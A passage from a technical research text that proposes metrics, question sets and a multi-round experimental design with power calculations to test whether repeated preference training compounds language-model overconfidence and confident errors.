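| Each half loses 10 points of accuracy | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 20% |

In the second row, the odds implied by each claim are nine times higher, so 90% becomes 98.8% and 50% becomes 90%. In the third row, the model makes the same claims as before, but a reader can no longer use them to judge which answers to trust. ECE, the Brier score and the share of confident answers that are wrong are nearly the same in both rows. However, the signed gap is 24 points in the second row and zero in the third, while AUROC is unchanged in the second and no better than chance in the third.

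Dividing the odds by nine would return the Brier score in the second row to 0.17. No such formula can restore the score in the third row, because answers at 90% and 50% are equally likely to be right. The best correction there is to claim 70% every time, which brings ECE to zero but lowers the Brier score only to 0.21.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real data. It compares several measures of confidence in Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence looked better on ECE (0.033, against 0.068 for agreement between samples), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near the average accuracy.

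To separate the two kinds of damage in practice, one can fit a correction to each round's model on half of the questions and test it on the other half:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{right})=\alpha+\gamma\,\mathrm{logit}(c)$$

The fitted $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how much the confidence scale needs to shift and stretch. Temperature scaling is the special case with $\alpha=0$. The drop in the Brier score after the correction measures the error that rescaling can remove. The gap between the corrected score and $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, the higher score from always claiming the average accuracy, measures how well confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

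The temperature used to correct a model's confidence has to be fitted on questions similar to those the model will answer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested temperature scaling on four models trained with RLHF or DPO. On multiple-choice questions, a temperature fitted on matching questions lowered a Tulu model's ECE from 0.18 to 0.02, but one fitted on a different kind of data raised it to 0.25. The mismatched data also raised Vicuna-7B's ECE, by a smaller amount, while the other two models improved. A developer therefore can't assume that one correction before release will undo several rounds of inflated confidence for every use.

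Inflation can also reduce discrimination. If another round raised the stated confidence in both claims in the second row to 100%, AUROC would drop to 0.50. Token probabilities might still differ, say 99.9% against 99%, but rescaling the stated percentages could no longer separate the claims. Ghosh and colleagues' models were already near this point, with 13,121 of 15,000 numerical claims at 90% or above.

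AUROC can also be misleading when it is computed across topics of different difficulty. In the first row of the table, the questions at 90% might all be about famous people and those at 50% about obscure painters. The model would then score 0.74 overall only because its confidence was higher on the easier topic, even though within each topic its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts its calculation to one kind of item for a similar reason. Evaluators should therefore compute AUROC within groups of comparable questions, especially if training changes the model's confidence on some topics more than others.

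### Why each sign of confidence needs its own curve

Small changes in how a model is asked for its confidence can change the result more than a round of training might. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. The models ranked the questions differently each time, with rank correlations of 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. This suggests that the three methods don't measure the same thing.

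In the answer-or-pass version, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence. Averaging stated confidence with the confidence inferred from these choices would hide this contradiction, and a developer who switched from one measure to the other between rounds could mistake the difference for an effect of training.

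Agreement between samples depends on the number of samples and the sampling temperature. With ten samples, it can only take values in steps of 0.1, and a higher temperature lowers it even when the model hasn't changed. Both settings therefore need to stay fixed across rounds, unlike in Meta's Llama 2 training.

Token probability depends on the wording around the answer. If a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6 and answers with that one token, the score is 0.60. If it puts the same answer in a sentence with eight other tokens at 0.99 each, the score, a geometric mean, rises to 0.94. Less predictable wording can lower the score, as it did for Zephyr after SFT. Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because every added token lowers the product. A better approach is to fix the opening words, such as "The painter was born in", and score only the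 tokens that name the town.

That measurement should accompany a measurement of the model's ordinary answers, since users don't supply the opening words. The prompt format also has to stay the same from round to round, because many of the chat models' confident errors disappeared when Huang and colleagues removed the usual markers. A base model may not be able to provide the starting point for every curve. When Ghosh and colleagues asked a Qwen2.5 base model for one of five labels, it used essentially two of them, and they had to abandon their planned comparison with the chat version. A curve for stated confidence should therefore start at SFT.

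### Scoring free text and hedges

Free-form answers are harder to measure because a grader must also decide whether each answer is right and how confident it sounds. Exact matching against an answer key is risky because preference training changes style. If a later model writes "7 March" as "March the seventh", a strict grader may mark it wrong, and overconfidence will seem to rise. In an audit by Ghosh and colleagues, people agreed with the automatic graders on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct mathematics answers that the graders had rejected for their formatting. An AI judge handles differences in wording better, but every round should use the same version of it, and people should check a sample of its verdicts from each round.

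Jin and colleagues measured the calibration of confidence with Sem-ECE, which is ECE calculated from how much sampled answers agree when grouped by meaning. This works for short facts, however they are worded. A long answer may contain ten claims, some right and some wrong, so evaluators have to score each claim separately or restrict the test to questions with a single short answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration for open-ended text an unsolved problem.

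Hedges should be scored on a scale that training can't change. Ghosh and colleagues at first gave each confidence label a value equal to how often answers with that label were right. This was circular, because any label would then look well calibrated, so they replaced these values with fixed ones. Phrases such as "I believe" also need fixed values. Before the first round, a group of readers could estimate the probability each phrase conveys, and those estimates would apply to every later model.

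Readers should see the answer with the fact blanked out, so that their own knowledge doesn't influence their rating. They should also ignore general disclaimers. "I can make mistakes, but he was born in Lyon" expresses no specific doubt about Lyon, and a model that learned to add such a disclaimer to every answer would seem to hedge more without becoming more informative.

### A fixed set of questions

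The model from each round should be tested on the same questions, none of which appear in training. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published design, comparing successive checkpoints of open models during pre-training. Checkpoints tend to get the same common facts right and the same obscure ones wrong, so a confidence score can do well at every checkpoint just by reflecting how hard a question is.

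They therefore also tested confidence on the questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. For Marin, an 8-billion-parameter model, measuring confidence by agreement among its most probable answers to trivia questions gave an AUROC of 0.89 on the full set but 0.76 on these questions. A method trained on the checkpoints under test reached 0.89 on the full set and 0.83 on these questions. Confidence tracked changes in the model's knowledge less closely than the full-set results suggested.

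Preference training would allow the same test. If a model gives a painter's birthplace correctly after round two but gets it wrong after round three, its confidence in its answer should have fallen. The test uses only questions that the model answers correctly in one round and incorrectly in the other, so pooled accuracy is always 50%, and even perfectly calibrated confidence can look wrong. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues correct for this, but it is simpler to count how often the right answer had the higher confidence. Answers that improved and answers that got worse should have equal weight as groups. Otherwise, a model that simply grows more confident over time will score well whenever most of the changes are improvements.

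Before the first round, one should also divide the questions by whether the base model knows the answer. A single answer is a poor test because the model may have guessed. With 20 samples per question, one could call a fact known if at least 15 are right, unknown if none are, and uncertain otherwise. One should then measure baseline accuracy on new samples. Otherwise, some questions that the base model missed by bad luck would seem to improve in round one even if training had no effect.

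| Group of questions | Most useful measures | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Accuracy, signed gap, refusals | Lost knowledge or needless doubt |
| Uncertain | AUROC, Brier score after rescaling | Loss of the ability to tell right from wrong |
| Unknown | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Confident errors about real facts |
| Invented | Share answered, average confidence | Pure confabulation |

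The questions in the last group are about people, places and books that don't exist. Any birthplace the model gives for an invented painter is a confabulation. Accuracy is always zero, so a rise in the signed gap can only come from a rise in confidence. The share of these questions the model declines is just as informative if one also counts how often it declines questions about real subjects, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the invented group. If training makes the model more likely to answer any question, refusals will fall in both groups. If the model loses the ability to tell invented subjects from real ones, the two refusal rates will move closer together.

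The questions about invented painters must not be recognisable by their wording. Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal states to predict whether repeated answers to a question would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a classifier that used only the question's words did at least as well as the earliest successful one based on internal states. Real and invented painters should therefore have similar names and appear in otherwise identical sentences. If a simple word-based classifier can still separate the two groups, the questions need rewriting.

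The set also has to be large. Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a calibration error of 2% takes more than 10,000 answers, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% can be detected reliably. Detecting a change in the signed gap on identical questions takes fewer answers, and 2,000 per group would probably be enough to see a shift of a few points.

Even secret questions can leak into later rounds, for example if someone reuses the test prompts to collect preferences or writes refusals for the invented names. To detect this, a developer can randomly set aside several reserve sets at the start and open a new one after each round, while continuing to use the main set. Because the sets were initially equivalent, a model that does clearly better on the main set than on the new one has probably learned from the main set.

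## An experiment that could show compounding

An experiment on compounding needs repeated rounds, with new judgements in each round and a calibration measurement after each one. Wolf and colleagues' loop is a good template, but it needs a larger policy, a stronger KL penalty and controls that separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of more training. The experiment also needs simulated raters to test the mechanism and human raters to show whether it operates in practice.

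### The training runs

Each run should last at least five rounds, because some effects appear late. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a verbal habit in a model and ran five rounds of RLHF. The habit spread at about the same rate in the first three rounds and clearly slowed only in rounds 4 and 5, once both answers in most new pairs had it.

All runs begin from the same SFT model. The researchers would need to include hedged answers in its SFT data so that it hedges fairly often. Otherwise, raters would have too few hedged answers to compare with confident ones. The researchers save the policy, the reward model and the comparisons after every round.

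The design crosses two choices, and each combination leaves different routes open for miscalibration to pass between rounds.

| | New preferences every round | First round's preferences reused |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the last policy | Weights, reference model and new answers | Weights and reference model |
| Restart from SFT | New answers | None |

In the runs with new preferences, the current policy generates two new answers to each of the same 10,000 prompts, and a new reward model is trained only on those pairs, so every reward model gets the same amount of data. Each round uses its starting model as the reference. A few extra runs could start each round from the last policy but keep the SFT model as the reference, which would separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the reference.

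The bottom-right combination repeats the same training with a different random seed, so it should show no trend. If a trend appears, something is wrong with the measurements.

A control condition runs one long round with as many updates as five ordinary rounds, say 10,000 if each ordinary round has 2,000. It uses one set of preferences, one reward model and the SFT reference. The learning rate should restart at the same points as in the repeated runs, and the researchers should measure the policy after every 2,000 updates. If confident errors rise as fast in the control as in the repeated runs, the extra training explains the rise.

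A second long round should use a fifth of the KL penalty, which in theory gives the same policy as five rounds with a moving reference and a fixed reward. If the two match in practice, repeating the rounds has only weakened the penalty, and a developer could limit the damage by raising $\beta$ or keeping the reference fixed.

The penalty must be strong enough for the reference to matter, and Wolf and colleagues' setting of 0.0001 was too weak. A $\beta$ of 0.5 would suit the premiums below.

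### Simulated raters

A simulated rater can follow a simple rule:

$$r(x,y)=k(x)\,c(y)+m\,a(y)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer, $a$ is 1 for an assertion without a hedge, and $m$ is the confidence premium. $k$ is 1 on prompts whose answer the rater knows and 0 on the rest. The researchers could set $k$ to 1 for a random half of the prompts and use the same half in every round. The rater then chooses between answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

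| Premium | Assertion chosen over an equally correct hedge | Predicted shift per round in log-odds, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.0 |

A written rule is a better rater here than a large reward model, because reward models already tend to favour confident answers and so can't provide a baseline with zero bias.

The condition with a premium of zero matters because answers can converge even when raters are unbiased, as they did when Wu and colleagues trained repeatedly against an answer key. If confident errors grow in that condition, the raters' preference for confidence is not the cause. If the premium is the cause, confident errors should grow about five times as fast at a premium of 0.5 as at 0.1.

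Another setting would test whether feedback can correct overconfidence by subtracting 0.2 from the reward for a false assertion whenever the rater knows the answer. With a premium of 0.1, asserting a false claim would then lower the reward on the half of the prompts where the rater knows the answer and raise it on the other half.

### Human raters

In the human arm, people judge the policy's new answers in every round. To measure the premium, the researchers mix in pairs of answers that make the same claim at about the same length, one flatly and one with a hedge, so both are right or both are wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the premium is the log-odds of choosing the flat version, in the same units as the simulated premium.

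The premium on wrong claims matters more than the premium on right claims, because it shows whether raters punish confident errors. The researchers should report the two separately.

Half of these pairs should be a fixed set written before round 1, and the other half should come from the current policy's answers. If the premium changes on both halves, the raters have probably changed, through practice or fatigue. If it changes only on the new pairs, the answers have changed.

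Detecting a premium of 0.1 takes about 3,100 judgements at 80% power, and detecting a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 between two rounds takes about 6,300 in each round. These numbers rise because judgements from the same person tend to agree. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) suggests that most human comparisons of machine translation systems are too small to detect the differences being tested, and this experiment could easily have the same problem.

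The experiment needs both arms. The simulated arm shows what a given premium does to a model, but that premium is made up and never changes. The human arm supplies the real premium, but nobody can set it to zero to see whether the growth stops. The human arm is also too expensive to repeat often. At 10,000 comparisons a round, one five-round run takes 50,000 comparisons and eight runs take 400,000, more than a quarter of what Meta collected for Llama 2.

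The researchers can put the human premiums measured in each round into the simulated rater and compare the resulting growth with that in the human arm. If growth is faster in the human arm, people are rewarding something the simulated rater's rule leaves out, such as detail or fluency.

### The outcome and what each hypothesis predicts

The main outcome is how often the model asserts a wrong answer, which means giving a false answer with confidence at or above a fixed cut-off. If $q_k$ is the share of test questions on which this happens after round $k$, the change in that round is

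$$\Delta_k=\ln\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}-\ln\frac{q_{k-1}}{1-q_{k-1}}$$

Log-odds suit the question because a constant premium adds a constant amount on that scale. A rise from 3.0% to 3.5% is a change of 0.16 in log-odds. The researchers should calculate a separate series for each sign of confidence.

A model that is wrong on 40% of questions can't assert wrong answers on more than 40% of them, so growth in the share of questions with asserted wrong answers may slow for that reason alone. That share can also rise because the model has lost knowledge, without any change in its confidence. Questions about invented people and places avoid both problems, since every answer to them is wrong.

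The first round can't reveal an effect of repetition, so the analysis should use the slope from round 1 to round 5. These are the patterns that each hypothesis predicts after round 1:

| Hypothesis | Last policy, new preferences | Last policy, reused preferences | Restart, new preferences | Human premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off shift | Flat | Flat | Flat | About zero |
| Constant additions | Steady rise | Steady rise | Flat | Steady |
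| Growing additions | Faster and faster rise | Steady rise | Rise | Grows |
| Additions that die out | Slowing rise | Steady rise | Return towards SFT level | Shrinks to zero |
| Correction by fresh feedback | Fall | Steady rise | Fall | Negative for wrong claims |

The second column is the same for four of the hypotheses because old preferences cannot get better or worse, so it is a useful baseline for measuring the effect of new answers.

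The last two rows assume that the premium starts positive and that reused preferences preserve it. In the simulated arm, the raters' rule is constant, so any shrinking or growth there must come from the reward model's estimate of the premium. For instance, the estimate may shrink when the policy stops producing hedges. The researchers can check this by scoring the fixed pairs with each round's reward model.

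Miscalibration in the long round with the ordinary penalty should level off under all five hypotheses if training gets close to its optimum. If it keeps rising, the ordinary rounds were too short to reach their optimum, and the fair measure of compounding is the slope in the repeated runs minus the slope in the long one. The researchers should specify this difference as the main comparison before they see any results.

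### The swap test

If confident errors do accumulate, the next step is to find what carries them from one round to the next. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model, which learns from the policy's own answers, while Wolf and colleagues found damage that stayed in the policy's weights. Pairing the reward model from one round with the policy from another would distinguish between these explanations.

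The experiment uses one run in which each round continued from the last policy with new preferences. In that run, the round 1 policy trained next against the second reward model, and the round 4 policy against the fifth. The researchers swap the two reward models and train each policy again for one round with the same settings, so the round 1 policy trains against the fifth and the round 4 policy against the second. The invented figures below show the change in log-odds if the problem lies in the reward model.

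| Starting policy | Second reward model | Fifth reward model |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After round 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the effect came from the weights instead, the rows would differ and the columns would match. A large value only in the bottom-right cell would mean that the effect requires both the late policy and the late reward model.

An early policy may write answers unlike any in the fifth reward model's training data, which could make the scores unreliable. To check for this, the researchers should repeat the test with reward models trained on the pooled comparisons from all rounds. DPO has no reward model to exchange, so they would exchange the preference sets instead.

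A positive result for the reward model could have two causes. Its training answers may have become worse, or it may have been too small to learn to tell knowledge from bluffing. Repeating the swap with a larger reward model would help distinguish these causes.

### How many questions

Confident errors are rare enough to need large tests. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, Tulu 3 made them on 2.8% of questions after DPO. To tell a rate of 3.0% from 3.5% with independent samples, 80% power and a 5% two-sided test, each checkpoint must answer

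$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.03\times0.97+0.035\times0.965\,]}{0.005^2}\approx 19{,}700$$

questions. The same change in log-odds from a starting rate of 20% would need only about 3,700.

Asking every checkpoint the same questions lowers the number needed, because much of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question for this reason. The bracket in the formula shrinks by $2\rho$ times the square root of the product of its two terms, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' confident errors.

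| Correlation | Earlier confident errors that disappear by the next checkpoint | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 19,700 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 9,900 |
| 0.8 | 13% | 4,000 |

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Pairing might help more with successive checkpoints of one model, since they might agree more than different models do. But the leaderboard figures are for accuracy, and confident errors could be less stable. A pilot run would show how much pairing helps here. Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that applies the correlation to a single model's variance. The shortcut gives only half the number of questions needed, so it would give about 4,900 here when the correlation is 0.5.

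Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test, and making up for that would take nine times as many questions. A test of factual confidence should therefore ask only one question about each painter, or treat all questions about a painter as a group.

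Sampling several answers to each question also helps. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study.

### How many runs

Asking more questions measures one run more precisely, but it can't show whether another run would have gone the same way. The five checkpoints of a run also share a history, so eight runs don't give 40 independent measurements. The safest analysis fits one slope to each run and then tests the slopes.

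Suppose eight runs have slopes with a standard deviation of 0.1. The smallest average slope they can detect is about

$$\frac{2.8\times0.1}{\sqrt{8}}\approx 0.1$$

per round. A rate of 3.0% after round 1 would then reach 4.4% after round 5. A t-test, which allows for having estimated the standard deviation from only eight runs, raises the figure to 0.12. Comparisons between conditions need larger effects, except when they can pool runs.

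| Comparison | Runs | Smallest detectable difference in slope |
|---|---|---|
| One condition against zero | 8 | 0.12 |
| One condition against another | 8 and 8 | 0.15 |
| One choice, averaged over the other | 16 and 16 | 0.10 |
| Whether one choice alters the effect of the other | 8 in each of four | 0.21 |

Eight runs per condition could therefore detect the predicted slope of 0.2 for the small premium, but only barely. Detecting a slope of 0.05 in one condition would take 34 runs. Three human runs could detect only slopes of about 0.33 or more, so the human arm is better for measuring the premium than its growth.

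With 10,000 questions, the choice of questions adds an error of only about 0.02 to each slope, so extra computing time should go to more runs.

The standard deviation of 0.1 is a guess. Even if a pilot of eight runs gave 0.1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.20. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer on how many random seeds such comparisons need. Their work supports Welch's t-test, which allows the two conditions to vary by different amounts, and cautions about false positives from bootstrap tests with few runs.

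Testing many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. With five main comparisons instead of one, the standard Bonferroni correction would require about 50% more runs.

### Cost and materials

The full simulated arm has three premiums, six conditions (four combinations and two long rounds) and eight seeds, or 144 runs. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 processor to run four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. At that rate, 144 five-round runs would take about 6,300 hours. All four combinations share their first round, so some of that time can be saved.

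A policy that small knows few facts, so one billion parameters is a more sensible minimum. If running time rises in proportion to model size, the full design would take about 15,000 hours. The researchers could then use about 20,000 more hours to repeat three conditions at 8 billion parameters with the small premium: the last policy with new preferences, the SFT restart with new preferences, and the long round. For comparison, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight processors.

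DPO would take less compute than PPO. The experiment could start from the settings Xie and colleagues published for a 4-billion-parameter model, which use 16 preference pairs per step and a frozen copy of the initial model as the reference. Their $\beta$ of 0.05 is a tenth of the value proposed here, so even the small premium could shift the log-odds by 2 in one round, which leaves little room to see growth.

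Tulu 3 is a good choice for the larger runs because its developers released the SFT checkpoint and training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, breaks down the Tulu 3 data and a newer open collection, Dolci, by source. A similar breakdown for hedging would show which sources to keep in the SFT mixture.

### What developers could publish now

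Companies that have already trained a model over several rounds of RLHF could run part of this experiment without any new training. If they kept the checkpoints, they could test each one on the same questions and publish accuracy, average confidence and the number of confident errors by round. Publishing the results for each question would let outsiders make paired comparisons between rounds.

Archived reward models are almost as valuable, because scoring a fixed set of pairs of flat and hedged answers with each one would show whether the premium grew, held steady or faded. The old comparisons could also show how many pairs in each round contrasted a hedge with an assertion, and how often raters chose the hedge. To make these results interpretable, developers would have to report each round's starting weights, reference model and KL penalty, and any changes to the raters or data.

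These records would describe one run per model, with many changes between rounds, so they couldn't identify a cause. They could still rule out some claims, as a pipeline in which confident errors fell for five rounds would show that growth isn't inevitable. The main obstacle may be that nobody measured calibration at the time, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that developers generally don't.

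### What small models can't settle

Experiments on small models could overstate or understate compounding. Small models have reward models with less capacity, which makes alignment collapse more likely and could exaggerate compounding. But small models' false answers may be easier to catch, so human feedback might correct them more effectively than it would a larger model's.

The researchers should also train all the weights, because LoRA seems to protect calibration and could hide the effect. If the slope is similar at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, it would be reasonable to expect a similar slope in somewhat larger models. Two sizes are too few to project a trend to the largest models, for which only the developers' own checkpoints can provide direct evidence.
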